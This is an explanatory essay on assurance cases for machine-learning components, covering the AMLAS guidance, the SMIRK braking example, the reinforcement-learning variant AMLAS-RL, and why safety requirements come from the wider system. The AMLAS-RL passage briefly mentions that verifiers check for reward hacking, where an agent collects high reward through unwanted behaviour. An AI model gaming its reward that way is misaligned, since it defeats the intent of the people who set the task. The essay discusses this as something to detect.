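# Assurance cases for machine-learning components and why their safety requirements come from outside

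## What is an assurance case, and what is a machine-learning component?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Companies write safety cases for railways, nuclear plants, aircraft, medical devices and oil platforms, and in several of these industries a regulation or standard requires one. More recently, engineers have begun to write them for parts of systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as the software a self-driving car uses to recognise pedestrians. The best-known guidance for such parts is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out how to build the argument stage by stage. AMLAS takes the safety requirements as an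 input from the wider system's safety process. They have to come from there because of how safety engineers divide up a system.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice of writing safety cases to disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Piper Alpha killed 167 people, and the Cullen Inquiry into it made 106 recommendations. The first was that every operator should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of its installations (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). British regulations of 1992 put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into law, according to a 1995 review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*.

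### Claim, argument and evidence

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is that the system has a particular property. The evidence consists of facts about the system's design, construction and tested behaviour. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claim.

The argument is the newer part. Developers who follow a conventional standard mostly produce the evidence it lists. Rushby's example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which list 71 objectives for the most critical software and give no explicit rationale for the methods they recommend. Developers who write an assurance case have to write down the rationale so that a reviewer can challenge it.

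Most arguments form a hierarchy. The top claim is too broad for any single test to settle, so the author splits it into subclaims, and splits those again, until each of the lowest claims is narrow enough for a report or an analysis to support directly. The steps are inductive, meaning that the subclaims give strong reason to believe the claim above them without proving it, because nobody can test a system in every circumstance it will meet. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore describes an assured system as one for which there are good reasons to believe that certain harmful behaviour will never occur or will occur very rarely, where "very rarely" is a stated rate such as once in a million demands.

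Context and assumptions also limit what a claim covers. Context specifies which device the claim is about, what the device is used for, and what "safe" means. An assumption is a statement the author relies on but does not try to support within the case.

A small example is an infusion pump that gives a patient measured doses of insulin. Hawkins begins with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A design document identifies the pump, a user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. He lists three hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. If we leave out infection and assume some evidence, a whole case fits into a few lines.

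- Top claim: in routine use, the pump's dosing is adequately safe.
- First subclaim: the risk that the pump delivers too much insulin, and so drives blood sugar too low, is as low as reasonably practicable. Evidence: bench tests that compare the delivered volume with the set rate, and an analysis of the cut-off that stops the motor.
- Second subclaim: the risk that the pump delivers too little, and so lets blood sugar climb too high, is as low as reasonably practicable. Evidence: tests of the alarm for a blocked or empty line.
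- Assumption: whoever fills the pump uses insulin of the strength for which it is set.

The argument here is the step from the two subclaims to the top claim. A reviewer might object that the right amount given at the wrong time also does harm. The author would then have to add a subclaim or show that the existing two already cover timing. The assumption can also fail. If a nurse loads insulin of double strength, every test result stays true, but the patient receives twice the dose. More testing of the pump cannot establish that the assumption holds, because it depends on what happens in the pharmacy and on the ward.

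### Drawing the argument

Researchers at York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and it is now the most common way to draw a safety argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The notation has six principal elements, including "goals", which are claims, and "solutions", which are references to evidence.

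| Element | Shape | Role | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | In routine use, dosing is adequately safe |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how the subclaims support the claim | Argue over each dosing hazard in turn |
| Solution | Circle | Refers to an item of evidence | Bench-test report |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Fixes the scope or the terms | User's guide, for "routine use" |
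| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Makes a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Insulin is of the set strength |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Gives the reason for a choice of claim or strategy | Official guidance calls for this test of "safe" |

Lines with solid arrowheads link a claim to its support, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context, assumptions and justifications. A context or an assumption applies to everything below the point where it is attached, so one statement about insulin strength, attached to the top claim, covers both subclaims. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. A hollow diamond marks a claim whose argument has not yet been developed.

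SCSC does not allow a goal to support itself, directly or through other goals, or to provide its own context. The pump's top claim therefore cannot supply its own definition of "adequately safe". Such rules govern only the form of an argument, and SCSC points out that drawing an argument does not make it true. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft dismissed that aircraft's safety case as essentially paperwork.

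The other common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the company Adelard developed. Rushby finds it much like GSN. The shapes differ and the arrows point the opposite way. CAE users focus more on justifying each step in writing, while GSN users focus more on the overall structure.

### From hazard to requirement

Most safety arguments start from hazards. A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident in certain surroundings. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, gives the example of a car that releases its brakes when it should not. The surroundings are not part of the hazard. Kelly's lecture slides, *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, apply this distinction to an airliner that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The hazard was an airframe travelling down the runway at about 170 knots without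 braking, while the standing water, a shift in the wind and an earth wall were part of the surroundings. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how often it would happen, usually by multiplying the two.

A component can contribute to a hazard without being dangerous by itself. The keypad of an infusion pump harms nobody while it sits on a workbench. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration has received reports of "key bounce", in which a pump's software reads one keystroke as several, so that a rate of 10 millilitres an hour can become 100. Safety engineers work downwards from the hazard to contributions of this sort and write a requirement at each level. For key bounce the chain might run like this:

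- Hazard: the pump delivers a drug much faster than the patient can safely take it.
- System safety requirement, a condition that the whole system must meet to keep the risk acceptable: the pump shall never deliver faster than the rate that the nurse has confirmed.
- Allocated safety requirement, the share of that condition which falls to one component: the keypad software shall register each press exactly once.

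The allocation depends on the rest of the design. If the engineers add a mechanical limit on the flow, the system relies less on the keypad software for safety, and they can relax the software's safety requirement without changing the keypad.

Engineers then check whether a product meets its requirements (verification) and whether those are the right requirements (validation). The Warsaw accident shows how a system can pass verification and fail validation. An Airbus A320 has spoilers on its wings and thrust reversers on its engines to slow it after landing. Deploying either in the air could be catastrophic, so the high-level safety requirement was that they must not deploy until the aircraft is on the ground. Software needs a more exact test of "on the ground". In simplified form, the designers let the spoilers deploy only if each of the two main landing gears carried more than 12 tons or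 the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. For the thrust reversers, they used only the weight condition.

On 14 September 1993 the crew of Lufthansa Flight 2904 came in slightly fast and banked to the right to compensate for an expected crosswind, but the wind had turned into a tailwind. The aircraft touched down still banked, with its weight on one gear, and the wheel on the ground slid over the wet surface without spinning up to 72 knots. Neither of the software's conditions for braking was met, and the pilots could not override it. In Kelly's rough reconstruction, the aircraft was 750 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, at 170 knots, with no braking. When braking began 12 seconds later, it was at 1,700 metres and still doing 154 knots. Two of the 70 people on board died.

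The software had worked exactly as its specification required. It had even met the high-level requirement as worded, since nothing deployed in the air. But when the designers turned that general requirement into a detailed one, they lost the other half of its intent, that the aircraft should be able to brake once it has landed.

### The "4+1" principles

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly wrote their 2013 paper because each industry had its own software safety standard, with its own terms and recommendations. They found five principles that hold in every domain despite these differences. They call them "4+1" because the last one determines how thoroughly developers must meet the other four.

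1. Define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards. Without the analysis that uncovers a specific failure such as key bounce, developers tend to write generic requirements for correct software, which can miss it.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements as they become more detailed. The A320's designers failed at this point.
3. Satisfy the requirements, and show it. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because a software error shut down its descent engines too early, and investigators judged the testing inadequate, especially for brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.
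4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. In 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth gave its crew false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had rightly been ignoring it, but a restart wiped out the record of the fault. When the back-up accelerometer failed too, the software went back to the broken one.
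5. The "+1": match the confidence in all this to the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station an independent hard-wired system stands behind the computerised one that protects the reactor, so the engineers need less confidence in the software than they would if it stood alone.

The three compared their principles with DO-178C and two other widely used standards, and found that all three standards covered the third principle well. The standards were weaker on preserving intent, and weakest on looking for new hazards that arise during software design.

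### A component that learns from examples

In all of these cases, programmers wrote the software to a specification, but machine learning (ML) mostly does without one. Nobody can write down which arrangements of coloured dots in a camera image amount to a stop sign, so developers assemble examples instead. In supervised learning, the kind of ML that safety guidance has focused on most, each example pairs an input *x*, such as a photograph, with a label *y*, such as "stop sign", which a person has usually attached by hand. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the task mathematically. It assumes that some unknown function *f* gives the right label for every input, so that *y* = *f*(*x*). Training searches for a second function, *h*, that approximates *f*. An algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of *h* step by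 step to reduce the "loss", a measure of how far *h* is from *f*. The result is the trained model. A single frame of high-definition video contains 1920 × 1080 × 3 values, or about 6.2 million, so no set of examples can cover more than a tiny fraction of what the camera might see. Developers therefore want *h* to generalise, meaning that it also gives the right answer for inputs that were not among the examples.

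An ML component is a part of a larger system, made up of a trained model and the hardware and software it runs on. Paterson and colleagues describe a self-driving car in which a camera feeds software that cleans up and shrinks each image. An object detector then draws a labelled box around each object it finds. A database tracks the objects, and a decision component uses it to control the brakes, accelerator and steering. The detector, which is an ML component, has no direct connection to the brakes, and whether a missed sign leads to a crash depends on the components after it and on the road.

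The operational design domain (ODD) of such a system is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to operate, such as types of road, weather and speeds. The ODD is part of the context for the claims in the car's safety case, so a safety claim that holds for dry motorways in daylight does not show that the car can drive safely through a town in snow.

An allocated safety requirement for an ML component looks much like one for a keypad. In an example from the AMLAS guidance of Hawkins and colleagues, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away from it. The requirement contains nothing about neural networks, training images or error rates, and it could also apply to a radar set with hand-written software. The 50 metres presumably reflects the car's speed and how long the car takes to stop.

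## How does the guidance build a safety argument for a machine-learning component?

AMLAS starts from a requirement like the one for the pedestrian detector and ends with a safety case for the component. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages with 17 activities, which a team carries out alongside the component's ordinary development. The activities use and produce 34 "artefacts", such as documents, data sets and the trained model.

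At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, which is a safety argument in GSN with blanks for the details of the system. Together, the completed patterns make up the safety case for the component.

| Stage | What comes in | What comes out | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | G1.1: the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
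| 2. ML safety requirements | Allocated requirements | ML safety requirements; results of validating them | G2.1: the model, as developed, satisfies the allocated requirements |
| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements; three data sets; a log of how the team made them | G3.1: the data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | G4.1: the development of the model is sufficient |
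| 5. Verification | ML safety requirements; verification data; the model | Verification results and log | G5.1: the model satisfies the ML safety requirement (one such claim for each requirement) |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; descriptions of the system and environment; operational scenarios | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour | G6.1: the component still satisfies its allocated requirements once it is part of the system |

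### From the top claim to the model

The context of G1.1 is the allocated requirements and the three descriptions that are inputs to the scoping stage, so the claim holds only for the described system in the described environment.

Below G1.1 the argument has two branches, one for the development of the model and one for its deployment. The upper part looks like this:

- G1.1: the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.
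  - Assumption A1.1: the system safety process has identified the requirements allocated to the component.
  - G2.1: the model, as developed, satisfies the allocated requirements.
    - G2.3: the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated requirements.
    - G2.2: the model satisfies the ML safety requirements.
      - G2.4: it satisfies those that concern performance.
      - G2.5: it satisfies those that concern robustness.
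  - G6.1: the component still satisfies the allocated requirements after deployment.

Performance here means a measured quantity such as accuracy. Robustness is the model's ability to keep performing when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data, for instance because the road has flooded or a sensor has failed.

Separating G2.2 from G2.3 matters because a model can fully meet a requirement that is wrong. The detector has to find pedestrians "in their correct position", but its output is boxes on an image, so the team needs a requirement about boxes. Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Another of their examples requires the component to detect a person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

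Under G2.2 (verification), the team shows that the boxes stay within the 10%. Under G2.3 (validation), it has to show that 10% is the right figure, meaning that boxes this accurate let the car locate the pedestrian well enough. The two usual methods for G2.3 are to have domain experts review the requirements, and to simulate a system that meets them and see whether it behaves safely. Ordinary tests of the model cannot show that the figure is right, because they use it as the pass mark. The A320's braking software in Warsaw would have satisfied a claim like G2.2 but not one like G2.3.

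Some allocated requirements do not fit into G2.2. Meeting a deadline in milliseconds, for example, depends on the processor as well as the model, so testing the model alone cannot verify it. The team has to list these requirements in a justification, and the engineers of the wider system have to deal with them.

### Where the outside input enters

Hawkins and colleagues call the system-level safety requirements, including targets for acceptable risk, "a fundamental input to the AMLAS process". They expect these requirements to be written by domain experts or derived from regulations. The team uses them to work out the component's share in the scoping stage, and tests the complete system against them in the deployment stage. Between these stages, it works only with requirements it derived from them.

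The team does not argue at either point that the system safety requirements are correct. G2.3 traces back only to the allocated requirements. If the detector should have found pedestrians at 70 metres instead of 50, because the car needs longer to stop, every claim from G2.1 down could still be true.

Assumption A1.1 covers this gap. In Paterson and colleagues' wording, the assumption is only that the system safety process "has identified" the allocated requirements. Hawkins and colleagues explain that it replaces a demonstration that these requirements are correctly defined. They place that demonstration outside the component's safety case and say that the safety case for the whole system should contain a full argument and evidence for it. The entire case for the component therefore depends on A1.1. If the allocated requirements are right, the component is safe enough for its role, but a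 reader who has only the component's safety case cannot tell whether they are right.

Information also flows upwards. The ML team has to analyse how the model's outputs can go wrong and report any new kind of failure to the people responsible for system safety, who may then rate a hazard as more serious. The team also has to record assumptions it discovers during the work. For example, it may realise that it has collected images only in good light, in which case the car needs a light sensor and a plan for dusk. The ML team can therefore show that the outside requirements are incomplete, but it does not decide how much risk is acceptable.

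### Data, and why the developers do not see all of it

G2.2 is a claim about one particular model and the data behind it. On the diagram, small black squares, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance claim points, mark where the argument relies on the model and the data. The author attaches a separate argument at each point, one about data (G3.1) and one about learning (G4.1), to justify confidence in these two items. This keeps the main line of reasoning, from requirement to test result, short enough to follow. Careless labelling, for instance, would not break any step in that line, but it would give a reader less reason to believe the test results, so the author has to address it in the argument about data.

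In the data stage, the team turns the ML safety requirements into requirements for the data, under four headings.

- Relevance: the data match the place of use. A model for British hospitals needs X-ray images from the types of machine that those hospitals have.
- Completeness: the data cover the range of conditions. For a detector of 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations.
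- Accuracy: the labels and measurements are right. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and others in which a model made 30% fewer errors after a change of labels. Three retinal specialists had at first labelled the images by majority vote, and then settled their disagreements by adjudication.
- Balance: no important group is too rare. Men supplied 93.6% of the data for a model from the company DeepMind that predicts acute kidney failure, though doctors would use it for women too.

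Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will never have complete data. The development team has to find the gaps and explain why they do not make the system unsafe. The data argument divides in the same way as the requirements argument. One claim is that data meeting the data requirements are good enough to build a safe model (G3.2), and another is that the actual data meet those requirements (G3.3).

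The team produces three data sets. Developers train the model on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. The verification data are used only once the developers think the model is ready for release, and the developers must not see them before then. Developers can get a model to handle any single image correctly by adding that image to the training set, but the model may still fail on similar images. If they knew which foggy junction was in the verification data, they could make the model handle that junction without solving its problem with fog.

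The people who collect verification data also have a different aim, which is to find realistic situations in which the model might break, such as a car with its headlights on full beam in fog and rain, on ice, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side of the road. Development data that represent normal driving are unlikely to contain such a case. Paterson and colleagues therefore do not ask for verification data to be balanced or complete, and expect difficult cases to be over-represented. How independent the verifiers must be depends on how critical the model is. A separate data set may be enough, or the work may have to go to another team or organisation.

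### Learning, verification and deployment

In the learning stage, developers usually produce many candidate models. Several may satisfy every requirement, and choosing between them involves safety. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a system that sorts patients with eye disease by urgency. On the same set of test cases, its model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times and one of the specialists did so 20 times. A different setting of the model might reduce this error but send more healthy people to hospital. Developers record their choice and reasons in the development log, which serves as evidence for G4.1.

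The team must verify each ML safety requirement with tests on the verification data, formal verification, or both. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the model has some precisely stated property. Finding a property that matters on the road is difficult. For example, the team could prove that the detector's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, but this would not show whether the detector works in rain. The team must therefore justify how it translates each requirement into mathematics, which raises the same issue as G2.3 at a lower level. For tests, Paterson and colleagues include a claim that the test data are sufficient to verify the *intent* of the requirement.

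If the model fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. It may collect more images of bright sunlight, train a different kind of model, or reconsider the ML safety requirements. The process does not prevent a team from relaxing a requirement until the model passes, but the team would have to support the new requirement under G2.3 and validate it against the same allocated requirement as before. Returning to an earlier stage can also reveal something about the hidden data, so the verification log has to record how the verifiers kept the data from the developers.

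In the deployment stage, the team connects the model to real sensors and the rest of the system. The system's designers have to expect the model to make errors and keep those errors from causing harm. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a pedestrian detector must be 80% accurate on a single image, and the car acts on the majority result from a series of images. The majority of five would be right about 94% of the time if errors in successive images were independent, but the real gain will be smaller because the glare or parked van that hides a pedestrian in one image is usually still there in the next.

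Paterson and colleagues revised this stage in 2025, which brought the number of activities to 18. The team now logs its assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings, and checks them against the real device. For example, a small on-board computer may store the model's parameters with fewer digits, and the team then has to repeat its tests on that computer. The revised argument also includes monitoring throughout the system's life. Some of this happens while the system runs, so that it can switch to a back-up when the model performs badly. The rest is a periodic check of whether the safety requirements still suit the place where people use the system. Clinical use of software that helps doctors to diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the diseased tissue on its map. The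 discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis, from which the safety requirements had come.

### What users of AMLAS have learned

Engineers have applied AMLAS in medicine, cars and spacecraft, and it has supported guidance for British defence and for the National Health Service in England. Festor and others used it for the AI Clinician, software that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were the hardest, according to Paterson and colleagues, because clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would count as unsafe and how the software's recommendations could lead to them. Hawkins and others built a full safety argument for a satellite system that detects wildfires, centred on the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Craft Prospect, a space company,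 first tried AMLAS on a simulated wildfire mission and has since used it in other work, according to a testimonial by one of its engineers on *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a web page of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York group behind the guidance.

Paterson and colleagues conclude that safety must be considered for the whole system, and that ML developers too often ask whether the technology is safe instead of whether the system around it is. They recommend using AMLAS together with guidance for complete systems. They also list problems they have not solved, including how to define precise measures for ML safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds. They judge that the published studies give "some evidence of applicability". The studies show that teams can follow the process. Paterson and colleagues report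 no comparison between components built with and without AMLAS, so we do not yet know how much safer the process makes a system.

### SMIRK, a complete example

The most detailed public example comes from outside York. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a two-year project in which Swedish researchers and engineering companies built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and a safety case for its ML component. They believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. They published the software, the data and the safety case so that others could examine them. SMIRK runs in a commercial driving simulator, and they warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

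SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the result. A second network compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar, and a set of simple rules excludes impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the result passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

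The team kept the ODD as small as possible. It is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or walks or runs in a straight line at constant speed.

The safety work began with a workshop on hazards, which identified two. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for a "ghost", the consequences can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to prevent it. The single system safety requirement was that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split it into a requirement to identify pedestrians (the "if") and one to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data (the "only if"). It then wrote requirements with numbers:

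- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- False detections within 80 metres do not exceed 0.1% per image.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.

These numbers are not equally well supported. The four seconds came from an earlier research system, and the team checked them by calculating braking distances at different speeds. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the range of 80 metres. The 93% comes from the AMLAS guidance, which gives 0.93 only as an example of a performance requirement. Borg and colleagues report that they confirmed the figure for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and later in tests of the whole system. Such tests can show that a car with a detector of this quality behaves acceptably in the simulated situations,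 but this is different from deriving the figure from a decision about how many missed pedestrians would be tolerable.

The step before the numbers also has little detail. AMLAS calls for a document that states the allocated requirements in terms that do not depend on any technology. Under that heading, Borg and colleagues list the two hazards and the decision to address them through ML safety requirements. SMIRK's safety case therefore gives a reader much more help in judging G2.2, whether the model meets its requirements, than G2.3, whether those requirements are the right ones. As evidence for G2.3, the team held a formal inspection. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements separately and then compared their findings. The inspection led to changes, including new requirements that the component recognise pedestrians whatever their size or appearance.

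For the data, the team ran 616 scenarios with each of eight simulated people, 4,928 in all, and 100 more with plain geometric shapes in place of people. It divided the people between the data sets so that no figure appeared in more than one:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes; woman in business-casual clothes; man in business clothes | Cylinder |
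| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes; man in business-casual clothes | Sphere; cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes; child; male construction worker | Cube; pyramid |

The model therefore first processed images of a child in the final verification. This is a stricter test than using images of the same figure in every set. But the simulator's catalogue contained no girls or female road workers, so the team could not test the model on them.

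Borg and colleagues completed all 34 artefacts and claim to have shown sufficient evidence for the use of ML in SMIRK. The safety case was large, even for one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather. They single out three lessons. First, simulated data are especially weak as examples of things that are *not* pedestrians, since a network that ignores a cube may still brake for a dog. Second, measuring an object detector is harder than it looks, and the project's members needed training in it. An image contains countless places where there is correctly no box, so the usual false-alarm rate is meaningless, and the team counted false detections per image instead. Third, the formula that ranks candidate models includes a decision about how to trade missed pedestrians against ghost braking, and everybody on the project has to agree on it.

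### Beyond supervised learning

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the system goes into use. Paterson and colleagues kept this focus in 2025 and set aside generative models such as large language models. The AI Clinician was already an exception, because its developers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards for the results of its actions. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labelled examples, so much of the data stage does not apply without changes.

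*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and calls the result AMLAS-RL. Instead of three data sets, the team writes three plans, for training, internal testing and verification, and the developers are not allowed to see the verification plan. The four data properties now apply to whatever generates the agent's experience, usually a simulator. For example, it has to reproduce real physics (accuracy) and cover the operating environment (completeness). The verifiers also look for "reward hacking", in which the agent collects a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. The scoping stage is unchanged, so AMLAS-RL also starts from allocated requirements and assumes that they are correct.

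The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination before its energy runs out. An obstacle and several zones that could damage the goods lie on the way. A hazard analysis found that spending a total of about 20 time steps in such zones during a mission would put the goods at substantial risk. The developers tested the trained vehicle in 1,000 random missions. The verifiers then ran 500 random missions and 250 that started close to the obstacle, and also calculated the results from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

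| Measure | Requirement | Internal test | Random verification | Start near obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | No more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

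The vehicle met all three requirements until it had to start near the obstacle, when it failed two. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to the data stage. The example supports hidden verification plans, since the developers' own test had not revealed the failures.

One requirement also changed its meaning in testing. The limit of 20 time steps applies to every mission, but the tests report an average, and many missions could exceed 20 even with an average of 15.94. Imrie and colleagues had decided that the allocated requirements needed no translation, because the learned controller has complete control of the vehicle. But replacing a limit with an average was a translation, and it would have needed a justification under G2.3. The measured success rate of 60.2% also cannot show by itself that the true rate is at least 60%, because with 1,000 missions the standard error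 is about 1.5 percentage points.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models differ even more from the detector in the AMLAS examples. A single model takes in camera images and plain-language instructions, and produces both driving actions and explanations in words. A passenger can tell the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods do not address hazards that come from the user's instructions. It proposes an approach called RAISE, and cites AMLAS and a version of AMLAS for reliability as earlier work.

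RAISE begins with a hazard analysis of the whole driving system. Yu and colleagues work out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each of nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection. They also list safe instructions and their proper results, which an ordinary hazard analysis leaves out. From this they derive two argument patterns, one for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts suitable ones. They try out the patterns on SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

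With RAISE, the people who build the safety case also write the safety goals. The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, and the goals below it come from a list of the system's functions, such as processing camera images properly. Yu and colleagues justify the goal of accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid too many penalty points on the way to the destination. These are presumably the points that a vehicle loses in CARLA's driving test, which is meant to compare driving systems. The penalty for a mistake in the test need not match the harm it would do on a road.

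## Why can the component not supply its own safety requirements?

A trained model, a large set of labelled examples and many test results are not enough for an ML team to work out what the component must do to be safe, so the team still needs assumption A1.1. There are four arguments for this. First, safety requirements concern the world around the component. Second, errors that look equal in a test can do unequal harm. Third, how bad each error is cannot be determined from the data. Fourth, how much risk is acceptable cannot be determined from any test result.

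The arguments do not all support the same conclusion, because "outside" can mean three things:

- Outside the model: the requirement does not follow from the trained model, its data or its test scores. An ML developer who looks up the car's braking distance and writes down "50 metres" has already gone outside the model.
- Outside the component's development: somebody other than the ML team sets the requirement, such as the carmaker's system safety engineers.
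- Outside the organisation: the requirement comes from another body, such as a regulator or a hospital that buys the software.

A1.1 places the requirements outside the component's development but not necessarily outside the organisation, since one company may run both the system safety process and the ML project.

### Requirements concern the world

Software engineers worked out this argument long before they had to deal with ML. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine (the computer and its software) from the environment (the part of the world it interacts with). In the paper's main example, the machine controls a lift. The customer wants the lift to come when somebody presses the button, and has no interest in what happens in the computer's memory. A requirement, in Jackson's sense, is a condition in the environment that we want the machine to bring about, and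 we can state it without mentioning the machine.

The lift's software can set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor, but it cannot observe the car's exact position. To bring the car to a floor, it depends on facts about the equipment. Each floor's sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car coasts for another 8 inches after the motor stops. The software therefore stops the motor when the sensor comes on, and the car comes to rest 0.25 inches below the floor. If wear lets the car coast for 12 inches instead, the same program leaves it 3.75 inches above the floor.

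Jackson writes the relationship as *E*, *S* ⊢ *R*:

- *R*, the requirement, is what we want to be true of the environment.
- *E*, the domain knowledge, is what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.
- *S*, the specification, is how the machine must behave. It mentions only what the machine shares with the environment, such as the motor switch and the floor sensors.

The symbol ⊢ means that anyone who accepts *E* and *S* can deduce *R* without knowing anything more about the environment. Jackson developed this model with Pamela Zave. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave describes how it grew from a paper of the early 1990s into its mature form in 1997. She writes that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

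The standard illustration is an aircraft's reverse thrust. In lecture slides for a Carnegie Mellon course, Machine Learning in Production's *Gathering Requirements*, Eunsuk Kang and Christian Kaestner reduce the Warsaw accident to three statements:

- *R*: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.
- *E*: the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.
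- *S*: the software makes reverse thrust available if and only if the wheels turn.

The slides use wheel speed and Kelly's account uses weight on the landing gear, but the logic is the same. *R* follows from *E* and *S*. On the wet runway *E* was false, so *R* failed even though the software met *S*.

Each "if and only if" contains two claims, and one can fail while the other holds. The designers relied on turning wheels to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. This held in Warsaw, but the converse failed, because the aircraft was on the ground and its wheels were not turning. The textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* gives only half of *R* as the requirement, that the reversers must not engage in the air, and attributes the accident to the assumption about the sensors. But the aircraft met that half. The other half is that the aircraft must be able to brake after landing, and an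 engineer could not discover this by studying the code and the sensor readings.

The pedestrian detector has the same structure. *R* is that the car does not hit anyone on the crossing, *S* is that the detector finds pedestrians from 50 metres away, and *E* includes the car's speed and brakes. If the car is travelling at 60 km/h, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in about 28 metres, so 50 metres is ample. Now suppose that engineers fit the same camera and detector to a tram on the same street. With the same speed and reaction time, but braking at only 2.5 m/s², the tram needs about 64 metres to stop. A detector that meets *S* perfectly will not prevent the collision, although its images, labels and test scores are the same as in the car.

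Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that hazards also belong to the environment. They give this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. They also report that investigations of modern aircraft accidents have traced every software failure to requirements that engineers had not properly validated, and none to a failure of verification. This experience comes from conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby expect learned components to be hard to verify, so these components may fail because of inadequate verification as well as flawed requirements.

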